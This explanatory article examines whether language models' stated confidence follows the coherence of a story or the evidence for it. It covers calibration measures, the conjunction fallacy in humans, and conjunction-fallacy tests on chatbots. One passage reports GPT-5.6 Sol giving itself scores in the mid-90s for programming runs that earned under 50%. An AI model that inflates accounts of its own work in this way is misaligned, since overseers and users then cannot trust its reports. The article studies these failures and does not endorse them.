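# Whether language models' stated confidence follows the coherence of a story or the evidence for it

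## What confidence, coherence and evidence mean here

A large language model is a program that generates text, and it can give a figure for how likely its answer is to be right. Psychologists have long known that people tend to find a detailed, consistent story more probable than a bare one, even when the detail tells them nothing about whether the story is true. Researchers now test whether language models also give higher figures for such stories.

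Suppose a user tells a model that a warehouse fire started at night, in a storeroom with forty-year-old wiring, and asks how likely it is that an electrical fault caused it. The model answers 60%. The user then asks again in a new conversation, adding that the night watchman was halfway through a cheese sandwich when he smelled smoke. This detail makes the scene easier to picture, but the watchman would be just as likely to be eating a sandwich if the cause were arson. If the model now answers 70%, the ten-point increase did not come from evidence.

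For a statistician, evidence for a claim is anything that is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable it is. The old wiring has a ratio above 1 for an electrical fault. The sandwich has a ratio of exactly 1, so it is an uninformative detail and should not change confidence.

### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

A language model builds its text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities at each step, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain:

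$$P(a \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_T \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{T-1})$$

Here q is the question and a is an answer of T tokens, numbered in order. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Canberra" in two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. The probability of the answer is their product, 0.72. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because the product includes more factors below 1, so researchers often take the T-th root, here about 0.85, to compare answers of different lengths.

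A token confidence is any score that researchers compute from these probabilities. In another version, they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and divide the probability of the token "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Verbalized confidence is the number a model writes when asked how confident it is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask models for a whole number from 0 to 100 alongside the answer to a four-option question, and explain that 25 stands for a random guess. A reply might be "A, 75". This works with any model, including those whose developers do not release token probabilities. The number is generated text and may not match the token confidence. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest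 in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, found only a weak correlation between the two in older models.

Sampling confidence is the share of a model's sampled answers that have the same meaning, so it can be measured without a stated number or access to probabilities. The same question can yield different answers because the software can pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, drew 16 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and 12 of the 16 answers are "Canberra" and 4 are "Sydney", its sampling confidence in Canberra is 0.75. If all 16 are "Sydney", its sampling confidence in Sydney is 1.0, even though the answer is wrong.

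### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy: of all the answers with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N} \left| \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \right|$$

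Here M is the number of bins, N the number of answers, and n_m the number of answers in bin m. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. The vertical bars remove the sign, so ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Researchers subtract accuracy from mean confidence to tell them apart.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1 is perfect.

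A model can have calibration without discrimination, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy on average but doesn't help identify its mistakes. Suppose it answers ten questions, states 70% confidence in every answer, and gets seven right. All ten answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. Each of the 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 10.5/21, or 0.5.

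If a second model gets the same seven answers right, with 99% confidence in each of them and 95% in each of the three errors, every correct answer ranks above every error and the AUROC is 1. But all ten answers fall in the top confidence bin, where mean confidence is 97.8% and accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is 0.278. Someone who takes the 95% literally will accept all three errors, even though sorting the answers by confidence would put them at the bottom.

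Both measures describe a set of answers, so their values depend on which answers are in the set. Matta and colleagues point out that a model with perfect calibration on a whole benchmark can be badly calibrated on one topic within it.

### Two meanings of coherence

Story coherence is how well the parts of an account fit each other and familiar patterns. For example, old wiring, a smell of burnt plastic and an owner who kept putting off repairs make a coherent story of an electrical fire. The story may still be false, and practised liars usually tell coherent stories.

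Probabilistic coherence means that a set of stated probabilities obeys the rules of probability. A model breaks those rules if it gives 60% to an electrical fault as the sole cause of the fire and 60% to arson as the sole cause. Either figure could be reasonable alone, but together they add up to more than 100%.

Matta and colleagues, working mostly with one open-weight reasoning model from the Qwen family, found that confidence scores can badly violate the rules of probability. The confidences in rival answers to a single question should sum to 1. With verbalized confidence, the sum missed 1 by about 5 on average, because the model rated several incompatible answers as nearly certain. They also tested two-step questions, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Getting the whole question right cannot be more probable than getting the second step right once the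 first answer is given, yet sampling confidence broke this rule on 31% of questions. Verbalized confidence broke it on only 4.9%, but that lower rate is an artefact of saturation, since scores crowded near 100% have hardly any room to exceed one another.

The two kinds of coherence can conflict. A detail that makes a story more coherent may lead a judge to give the story a higher probability, even though adding a detail can never make a story more probable. Only story coherence is suspected of inflating confidence, since probabilistic coherence is a standard for checking the resulting numbers.

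### The hypothesis as a test

The question is whether a model's confidence in a claim rises as the account gains detail and internal consistency, while the evidence for the claim stays fixed. To test this, an experimenter writes pairs of questions whose two versions differ only in uninformative detail, or only in how well the parts fit together. The experimenter measures confidence the same way for both versions and averages the difference over many pairs. A clear rise in confidence with the added detail or better fit supports the hypothesis, while no change or a fall counts against it.

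The added text can be part of the evidence, as the sandwich was, or part of the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. It can also be part of the claim itself. The right response is then different, because a longer claim has more ways to be false and its probability can only fall or stay the same.

Such a test needs many pairs, because confidence also changes for trivial reasons. When Matta and colleagues worded each of 1,500 factual questions in two ways with the same meaning, sampling confidence differed between the wordings by 0.163 on average. A rise in confidence after adding a detail to one question is therefore weak evidence; confidence has to shift in the same direction across many questions. The added length might also affect confidence, so a careful design would compare the coherent detail with an equal amount of text that does not fit the story.

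### How well calibrated current models are

Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Most of the available figures come from outside researchers.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the gap depended strongly on difficulty. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from a law school admission test and underconfident on easier science questions. In one task they guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated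 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. For twenty years, they stated 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

Somewhat newer models differ widely in calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and measured ECEs from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had an ECE of 0.053.

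For the flagships of mid-2026 the task seems to matter as much as the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example:

- On spotting AI-made portraits, its mean confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026).
- On questions about financial documents, Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, recorded a mean of 98.5% against 82.9% accuracy. This evidence is weaker. There were only 41 questions, and the automatic grader failed some correct answers, which exaggerates the gap.
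- On programming tasks, *AgentTime* (2026) found that the model consistently overrated its own work, with some self-assigned scores in the mid-90s for runs that earned less than 50%. Anthropic's Opus 5 mostly underrated its own.

The widest gap for this family comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the Ultra version of the model list open conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving, and then had it try to solve them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the mean stated chance was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine (10.3%), and the ECE was 0.513. The AUROC was 0.714, so the model still tended to give higher chances to the problems it solved. Part of the gap may come from selection, since choosing problems by their high ratings tends to pick ones the model overrated.

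A more accurate model is not always better calibrated, either. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, measures calibration error with a variant of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging. The top entry answers 54.8% of questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39 points. The second entry answers 46.5% correctly and has an error of 20 points. Many of the least accurate models have errors above 80 points.

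Small models can be even further off. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using several wordings of each prompt. For five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, mean verbalized confidence on MMLU-Pro, a hard benchmark with ten options per question, was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. The overconfidence persisted when the researchers reworded the request for confidence. Accuracy was only 16 to 29%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, so a model that wrote "90%" after every answer would show a gap of about that size.

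The same audit shows that measurement choices can change the results. Token confidence can be the raw probability of an answer letter, or that probability divided by the total for all the valid letters. Switching between these definitions changed ECE by 0.149 on average. On another benchmark, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning appeared to cut accuracy by 72 to 88%, but only because the scoring program read the first character of the reply as the answer. An error like that looks like overconfidence if nobody checks the scoring. The MMLU-Pro confidence figures leave out the step-by-step prompt.

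None of these gaps shows that confidence follows coherence. Overconfidence is a gap between confidence and accuracy over a set of questions, whereas the hypothesis is about how confidence changes when one question gains detail. A model that stated 90% for everything would be badly overconfident on hard questions, but adding the watchman's sandwich would not change its stated confidence. An underconfident model's confidence could still rise ten points when the sandwich was added.

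The gap also has explanations that don't involve story coherence. Michael and colleagues attribute much of their result to noise. In their account, confidence responds less to difficulty than accuracy does, so it ends up too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that six open-weight models gave up to 26% more confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. The answer was identical in both cases, so its coherence cannot explain the difference.

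The mathematics study comes closer to supporting the hypothesis. Khaitan and colleagues write that in the failures, confidence repeatedly "mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof", as one would expect if a coherent argument raises confidence more than it should. But they did not compare plausible and implausible approaches with the same chance of success. Problems with higher ratings were also solved more often in their data, so plausibility may have been partly good evidence that an approach would work.

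Overconfidence can hide the effect of a vivid detail. In the document test with only the relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100%, so a vivid detail could hardly raise it. Finding no rise on such questions is weak evidence that the effect is absent. A better test would use questions on which the model's confidence starts well below 100%.

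## When added detail should change confidence

An experimenter has to know whether the added detail is part of the claim or the evidence before calling a rise in confidence a mistake. This applies to both people and language models.

### Detail in the claim

Suppose an investigator puts the probability that the warehouse fire was arson at 0.05. The investigator also thinks that, if it was arson, there is a 0.3 chance that the owner set it for the insurance money. The longer claim, that the fire was arson and the owner set it for the insurance, then has this probability:

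$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) = 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.015$$

Here A is arson, B is the owner's part in it, and P(B | A) is the probability of B if A is true. Since P(B | A) is at most 1, the product is at most P(A), which is the conjunction rule. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) stress in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that the rule holds whether or not A and B are independent, so it applies even when the parts of a story are closely linked. If owners seeking insurance money set every arson fire, P(B | A) would be 1 and the longer claim would be as probable as the shorter one.

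A story made up of likely steps can be much less likely than any one of them. If a story has five steps, each 90% likely given the steps before it, the whole story has only about a 59% chance of being true.

The rule applies to details that someone asserts as part of the claim. If the investigator finds a document showing that the owner tripled the insurance cover a week before the fire, arson becomes more probable, because the document is evidence. If a storyteller only guesses that the owner tripled the cover, the story becomes less probable, because it contains one more thing that could be false. The same sentence can therefore raise or lower a probability, so a fair test has to make clear whether the judge should take the detail as given.

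### Detail in the evidence

The effect of evidence is easiest to work out in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule says that new evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

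Suppose the probability of arson starts at 0.1, and a neighbour reports seeing a stranger leave with a petrol can. If such a report is three times as likely if the fire was arson as if it was not, the odds of arson rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 0.25. If a second neighbour, who has not spoken to the first, reports the same thing, the odds triple again to 9:9, a probability of 0.5.

The second tripling assumes that the two reports are independent. The second report's ratio is how much likelier that report is under arson than otherwise, *given that the first report already exists*. If the second neighbour only repeats what the first one said, the repetition would have happened whatever caused the fire, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.25. The same is true if one author wrote both reports and the second adds nothing to the first.

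Partial copying falls between independent reports and full copying. Suppose each neighbour would report a stranger with probability 0.6 after arson and 0.2 otherwise, but half the time the second neighbour copies the first. Given the first report, the probability of a matching second report is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 after arson and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 otherwise. The ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, so the second report raises the probability of arson only from 0.25 to 0.31, because copying makes a match likely even without arson.

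When a story has a single author, the agreement of its parts gives it little support, because the author can easily make them agree, but it can still provide some. If 90% of true accounts are consistent and only 60% of invented ones are, consistency has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a probability from 0.1 to 0.14. A judge who becomes slightly more confident in a more consistent account may therefore be reasoning well. To show an error, the experimenter needs details whose likelihood ratio is clearly 1, and people can disagree about which details qualify.

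No such argument applies when the detail is in the claim. Rating the longer claim as more likely than the shorter one breaks the rules of probability, whatever anyone believes about arson or insurance. This is one reason the best-known experiments on people put the detail in the claim.

### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, she studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear protests. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

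Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is representativeness, which means that people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a mental model, in this case their picture of Linda. A different group ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class, and 85% of them put the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. Average rankings for resemblance and for probability correlated at 0.98. When the researchers left out the personality sketch and described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. The added detail raised the judged probability only when it fitted the description.

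In other problems, the added detail fits another part of the claim. The researchers told students that a health survey had picked a Mr F. at random, and 58% wrongly judged it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was instead an unrelated Mr G., each part was as probable as before, but his age had no bearing on Mr F.'s heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%. Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of story coherence, though the remaining errors must have some other source.

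Forecasts show the same pattern. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none could notice the contradiction.

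Expertise in the subject did not prevent the error. Practising physicians ranked a rare symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the rare symptom alone in 91% of cases on average. Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was obvious. Among doctoral students in decision science, 85% broke the rule for Linda when the two statements appeared in a list of eight. In a separate group of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated only the two statements, 36% broke it.

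Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed these problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make the mistake in daily life. The mistake might still matter there. For example, a lawyer who fills gaps in a case with guesses about motive or method makes it more coherent and perhaps more convincing, even though each guess can only lower the probability that the whole account is true.

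### More confidence from consistent or plentiful evidence

Kahneman and Tversky had already studied what happens when the extra material is evidence, in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They asked people to predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests, and told them that all the tests predicted grades equally well but that the tests in only one pair were highly correlated. Participants were more confident predicting from the correlated pair, whose scores tended to agree.

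The correlated pair is in fact the worse guide. If each test has a correlation of r with grades, and the tests have a correlation of ρ with each other, the best combination of the two accounts for this share of the variation in grades:

$$R^2 = \frac{2r^2}{1 + \rho}$$

If two tests each have a correlation of 0.4 with an outcome, together they account for 32% of its variation when they are uncorrelated with each other, but only 18% when their correlation is 0.8, because the second test mostly repeats the first. *On the Psychology of Prediction* uses the term "illusion of validity" for the confidence people feel in fallible judgments when the prediction fits the information well.

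Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965) measured how confidence and accuracy changed as judges received more information. Oskamp gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, the life story of a real young man in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 five-option questions about his behaviour and attitudes and stated how confident they were. Between the first and last instalments, mean confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while accuracy rose from 26% to 28%. Guessing would give 20%.

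Oskamp's result is weaker evidence about coherence than the test pairs. The later instalments gave a fuller picture of the man, but they also made the file longer, and no group read an equally long file whose parts did not fit together. The judges may have become more confident just because they had read more. The instalments also contained true facts about the man, so some rise in confidence would have been justified if the judges had been able to use them.

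### Did participants misread the question?

Some psychologists doubt that the Linda problem reveals a reasoning error. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited*, argue that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "credible". Listeners normally assume that a speaker gives information for a reason. If the question were only about the size of two groups, the description of Linda would be irrelevant, so participants assume they are being asked which statement best fits the description. On that reading, "feminist bank teller" is a sensible answer.

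If this explanation is right, the fallacy should be common when the question uses the word "probability" and rare when it uses a word with only a numerical meaning. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students to solve the problem and then explain "probability" to an imagined participant who did not know the word. Fifteen of the 18 committed the fallacy, and only 7 of the 39 paraphrases of "probability" were mathematical. The researchers then asked other students how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. In one study, none of the 20 students gave a higher number for feminist bank tellers, and in another, 3 of 23 did.

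Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar drop with frequencies, but they thought it came from picturing a concrete group of people, which makes it easier to see that one class contains the other. To separate the two explanations, Hertwig and Gigerenzer kept the 200 women but asked for the *probability* that one of them, drawn at random, was a bank teller. The error rate was 67%, far closer to the original result. The wording clearly matters, although the groups were small and, by Hertwig and Gigerenzer's own account, about half of the usual gap between the two formats comes from asking for numerical estimates instead of rankings.

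It does not seem to explain everything, because errors persisted when Tversky and Kahneman removed the word. When they asked students which statement about Linda they would rather bet $10 on, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. In another experiment, students bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and won $25 if the sequence they chose came up. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence is closer to the die's mix of colors but can only appear if the shorter one does. Among students playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that players may have thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds in any order, in which case the longer option was the better bet.

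Participants might also misread "bank teller", when it appears next to "bank teller and feminist", as meaning a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore changed it to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. That is well below the original 85%, so misreading may account for part of that figure.

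A later version of the objection was that "and" does not always mean, in ordinary speech, that both things are true. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, ran two experiments that controlled for how participants understood "and", and the results contradicted this explanation. They also point out that researchers have developed many controls for misreadings of "probable", "and" and the single statement, and none has made the effect disappear.

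### Do people judge support instead of probability?

On another account, people do make an error, but they make it by soundly judging the wrong quantity. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, suggest that people assess how strongly the description supports the added detail. Linda's past is good evidence that she is a feminist, and people let this support affect their judgment of the whole statement.

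Support depends on how much the evidence changes a probability, and it can be strong while the probability stays low. Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2021) use a measure that runs from −1 to +1:

$$\text{support} = \frac{P(E \mid H) - P(E \mid \text{not } H)}{P(E \mid H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 scores 0, and a ratio of 3 scores 0.5. A ratio of 20 scores about 0.9, but it would raise a claim's probability from 0.001 to only 0.02.

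If the account is right, a well-supported detail will cause more errors than a detail that is probable for unrelated reasons. *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation* (Fisk, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this by Katya Tentori's group, who described a man with a degree in violin performance. Participants compared the claim that he is an expert mountaineer with a longer claim, which added either that he gives music lessons or that he owns an umbrella. Most people own umbrellas, but a violin degree is no evidence of owning one. As predicted, participants committed more fallacies when the added detail was the music lessons.

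Fisk and colleagues then looked for the same relation in 80 people, who judged the probabilities in five short stories and rated how strongly each added detail was supported. In the three stories that came with a description, including Linda's, people who saw more support for the detail were not significantly more likely to commit the fallacy. In the other two, where one part of the claim supported the other, the ratings predicted the fallacy, but only in a statistical model that allowed for differences between individuals.

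This is a real problem for the account, though it doesn't directly contradict the umbrella result. Fisk and colleagues chose only well-supported details, so they were mostly comparing strong support with slightly stronger support. Tentori's group ran a clearer test by comparing a supported detail with an unsupported one.

The umbrella is also a useful control for studies of story coherence. If experimenters add only details that fit the story, they cannot tell whether confidence rose because the details fit or because any probable detail would have raised it.

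### Is it correct reasoning with noise?

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that people follow the rules of probability but make random mistakes along the way. In their model, a person estimates a probability by recalling cases and counting those that match, and has some chance d of misreading each case. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is:

$$(1 - d)P + d(1 - P) = d + (1 - 2d)P$$

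With d = 0.1, a true probability of 0.05 gives an average estimate of 0.14, and a true probability of 0.015 gives 0.112. The averages stay in the right order, but they are close enough that the longer claim will sometimes get the higher estimate by chance.

The model predicts that the fallacy will be most common when the two true probabilities are nearly equal, which happens when the added detail is very likely anyway. If the error rate is the same for both claims, the longer one should get the higher estimate less than half the time. Explaining the 85% fallacy rate in the Linda problem therefore requires a further assumption. Costello and Watts allow a higher error rate for conjunctions because they combine more parts. Raising d to 0.15 for the longer claim increases its average estimate to about 0.16, above the 0.14 for the shorter one.

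The noise model has trouble explaining the violinist problem. Owning an umbrella is very likely, so adding it barely lowers the true probability, and noise should produce more errors there than with the music lessons. Tentori's group found the opposite. The model also has trouble with the case of Mr F. and Mr G., where giving the age to another man halved the error rate. It can partly explain that drop, because heart attack patients are over 55 more often than men in general, so the two probabilities are closer together when both details belong to one man.

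Three decades earlier, Tversky and Kahneman had rejected this general view that people's judgments are consistent beliefs with errors added. Noise probably still contributes, in language models as well as in people, so some pairs of claims will be ranked in the wrong order by chance. Reversals would suggest an effect of coherence if they were more common for details that fit the story than for equally probable details that don't, and if they persisted after averaging many answers to each question.

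## Conjunction-fallacy tests on language models

Soon after ChatGPT came out, researchers gave it the Linda problem. Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) report in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* that ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, consistently committed the conjunction fallacy in early tests. The day after Gaurav Suri described the finding in a widely read social media post, ChatGPT gave the right answer. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had corrected the error with further training on human feedback. Later studies mostly use new stories with the same logic, because a famous puzzle can stop working as a test so quickly.

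### An artist who likes to read

Suri and colleagues wrote a new scene in which a woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in the corner of a café. They asked GPT-3.5 whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. It chose the longer description in 18 of 20 separate conversations, chose "an artist" once, and declined to choose once. Of 20 people recruited online, 10 chose the longer description.

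Adding that the woman likes to read gives almost no new information, because she is already reading in the scene. If 10% of women who fit the scene are artists, and 95% of those artists like to read, the probability that she is an artist is 10%, and the probability that she is an artist who likes to read is 9.5%. Choosing the longer description is still an error, but in this example the probabilities differ by only half a percentage point.

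People's answers split evenly, as could happen from random noise in judging two nearly equal probabilities. But their explanations suggest that they weren't guessing. All ten who chose "an artist" pointed out that a combination is less likely than one of its parts, and the other ten said the woman looked like an artist who likes to read. Like the second group, GPT-3.5 justified the longer description by matching it to the details of the scene. The one time it chose "an artist", it did not mention the conjunction rule and said only that a woman who is reading may not like to read.

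All 20 trials used the same prompt, so the result of 18 out of 20 shows how GPT-3.5 usually answered this question but is weak evidence of how it would answer others. Suri and colleagues also didn't test a version in which the added detail clashed with the scene, so their results can't distinguish a preference for coherent detail from a preference for detail of any kind.

### Labels in place of suggestive words

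If a model chooses the longer description because it fits a stereotype, hiding the stereotype should make that choice less frequent. Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, tested this with the same café scene. With the original wording, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 chose the longer description in all 60 of their trials. Google's Gemini chose it once and declined to choose 19 times.

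The researchers then replaced the suggestive words with meaningless labels, so the model had to choose between "X is b321" and "X is b321 who likes to 4l5i". In one version, each label in the scene came with a neutral description such as "a property describing their hair". Correct answers rose from 0 of 80 to 13 of 40 with these descriptions and 14 of 40 without them.

The totals don't show how much the models differed. GPT-4 was right ten times out of ten with the neutral descriptions and once out of ten without them, while Gemini was never right with them and always right without them. Llama 2 was wrong every time. A method whose success depends this much on the model and on a small change in the prompt has not removed a cause of the error common to all the models.

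Both labelled prompts also ended with two lines about how the labels might be related. One line described b321 as an occupation possibly linked to the person's hair, and the other described 4l5i as a hobby possibly linked to what the person was doing. The labels hid the stereotype of an artist, but the prompt still presented the added hobby as fitting the scene.

In a follow-up with mostly newer models, Chadimová and colleagues set out the scene as a small table and tried the labels with and without those two lines. Each model answered each version ten times:

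| Model | Right with original words | Right with labels only | Right with labels and stated links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Mixtral-large-2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| All five (out of 50) | 11 | 32 | 14 |

The last two columns come close to a direct test of story coherence. The labels mean nothing in either version, so no stereotype can affect the answer. Telling the models that the hobby might be linked to the scene still cut correct answers from 32 to 14. The evidence is limited because three of the five models account for the whole drop and every trial used the same scene. The two lines also identify the labels as an occupation and a hobby, which could separately affect the answer.

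Coherence can't explain all the errors, since 18 of the 50 answers were wrong even with labels only, including all of Gemini's. One of Gemini's explanations was that the extra label suggested a more specific detail and so made the option more likely. An unexplained label can't fit a story, so this is a preference for detail itself.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering did better on the original café scene. OpenAI's o3-mini was right in 6 of 10 trials and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking in all 10.

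### Details that fit and details that don't

In a larger experiment, reported in *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used hundreds of stories and varied how well the detail fit them. They wanted to know whether models reason about such problems or react to their wording. They say a model has a token bias if rewording a problem without changing its logic shifts the model's answers in a predictable direction.

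In one story, Michelle is extremely hungry and finds nothing in the refrigerator. The model has to say whether she is more likely to buy food at the grocery store or to buy food there *because* of a stated reason. GPT-4 wrote the reasons, which were plausible in one version of these problems and deliberately irrelevant in the other. Other problems described a patient with a given disease and asked whether the patient was more likely to have one symptom or to have that symptom and a second one, which could be typical of the disease or unrelated to it. The shorter option is always correct.

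The researchers compared the two versions of 400 problems. Pairs in which a model gets both versions right, or both wrong, say nothing about the effect of fit, so the test uses only the pairs in which the results differ:

$$z = \frac{n_{\text{fit}} - n_{\text{misfit}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{fit}} + n_{\text{misfit}}}}$$

Here n_fit is the number of pairs in which the model failed only when the detail fitted, and n_misfit is the number in which it failed only when the detail did not fit. For GPT-4o, asked without examples, n_fit was 360 and n_misfit was 5. If fit made no difference, the 365 pairs would split about evenly and z would be near 0. Instead, z was 18.6, and chance alone rarely produces values above about 2.

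All nine models in the study showed the effect when asked without examples. It was weaker for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, with 241 pairs against 17, and stronger for Mistral Large, with 388 against 8. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step reduced the imbalance only to 281 against 3. After being shown three solved problems, GPT-4o made almost no errors, and the results differed in only one pair.

These results show that the added detail matters, because random noise alone can't explain them. GPT-4o was wrong on at least 90% of the problems with a fitting detail, while noise that affects both options equally should produce errors less than half the time.

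It is less clear that coherence is responsible, because an irrelevant reason is also an improbable one. If the longer option is that Michelle would buy food because her cousin plays the trumpet, it is almost certainly false, and a model can reject it without applying the conjunction rule. The experiment did not include a detail that is probable but unrelated to the story, like the umbrella in the violinist problem. A fairer version might use the longer option "Michelle would buy food and the shop would accept cards." If models still made far fewer mistakes with that detail than with a reason that fits the story, coherence would be the better explanation.

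Some of the fitting reasons also repeat the story. Michelle has already found an empty refrigerator, so "because she found nothing to eat at home" adds almost nothing to the claim. As with the woman in the café, the two options are then nearly equally probable, and a model could treat the reason as a given fact instead of an additional claim that might be false.

Jiang and colleagues also swapped names. In one problem, either Taylor Swift or an unknown "Lauren" is about to go on tour, and the options are that her first show is a flop, or that it is a flop but she eventually sells over a million tickets. Models tended to do better with the unknown name, but the difference was statistically significant in only 19 of the 54 combinations of model and prompt. Changing the name also changes how probable the added detail is, because a million tickets is a likely total for Taylor Swift and an unlikely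 one for an unknown singer.

### Puzzles that models have seen before

A language model can solve a famous puzzle by reasoning or from memory, because its training text probably includes many copies of the puzzle and its solution. To distinguish reasoning from memory, Peruchini and Teixeira (2024), in *Analyzing Large language models chatbots*, gave two chatbots both the Linda problem and a new problem with the same structure. The new problem describes Mary, a 22-year-old natural sciences student who is vegetarian, loves jogging and has three dogs. The chatbots had to say whether she was more likely to be a waitress, or a waitress who is active in the environmental cause.

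Each chatbot answered each problem 68 times. ChatGPT, again running on GPT-3.5, was right 98.5% of the time about Linda and 42.6% of the time about Mary. Gemini was right 92.6% of the time about Linda and 58.8% about Mary.

Much of Gemini's drop in accuracy came from inconclusive answers rather than the conjunction fallacy. Of its answers about Mary, 32.4% were inconclusive, for example because it called the two options equally probable, and about 9% chose the longer description. Counting the inconclusive answers as fallacies would make the effect look more than four times as large.

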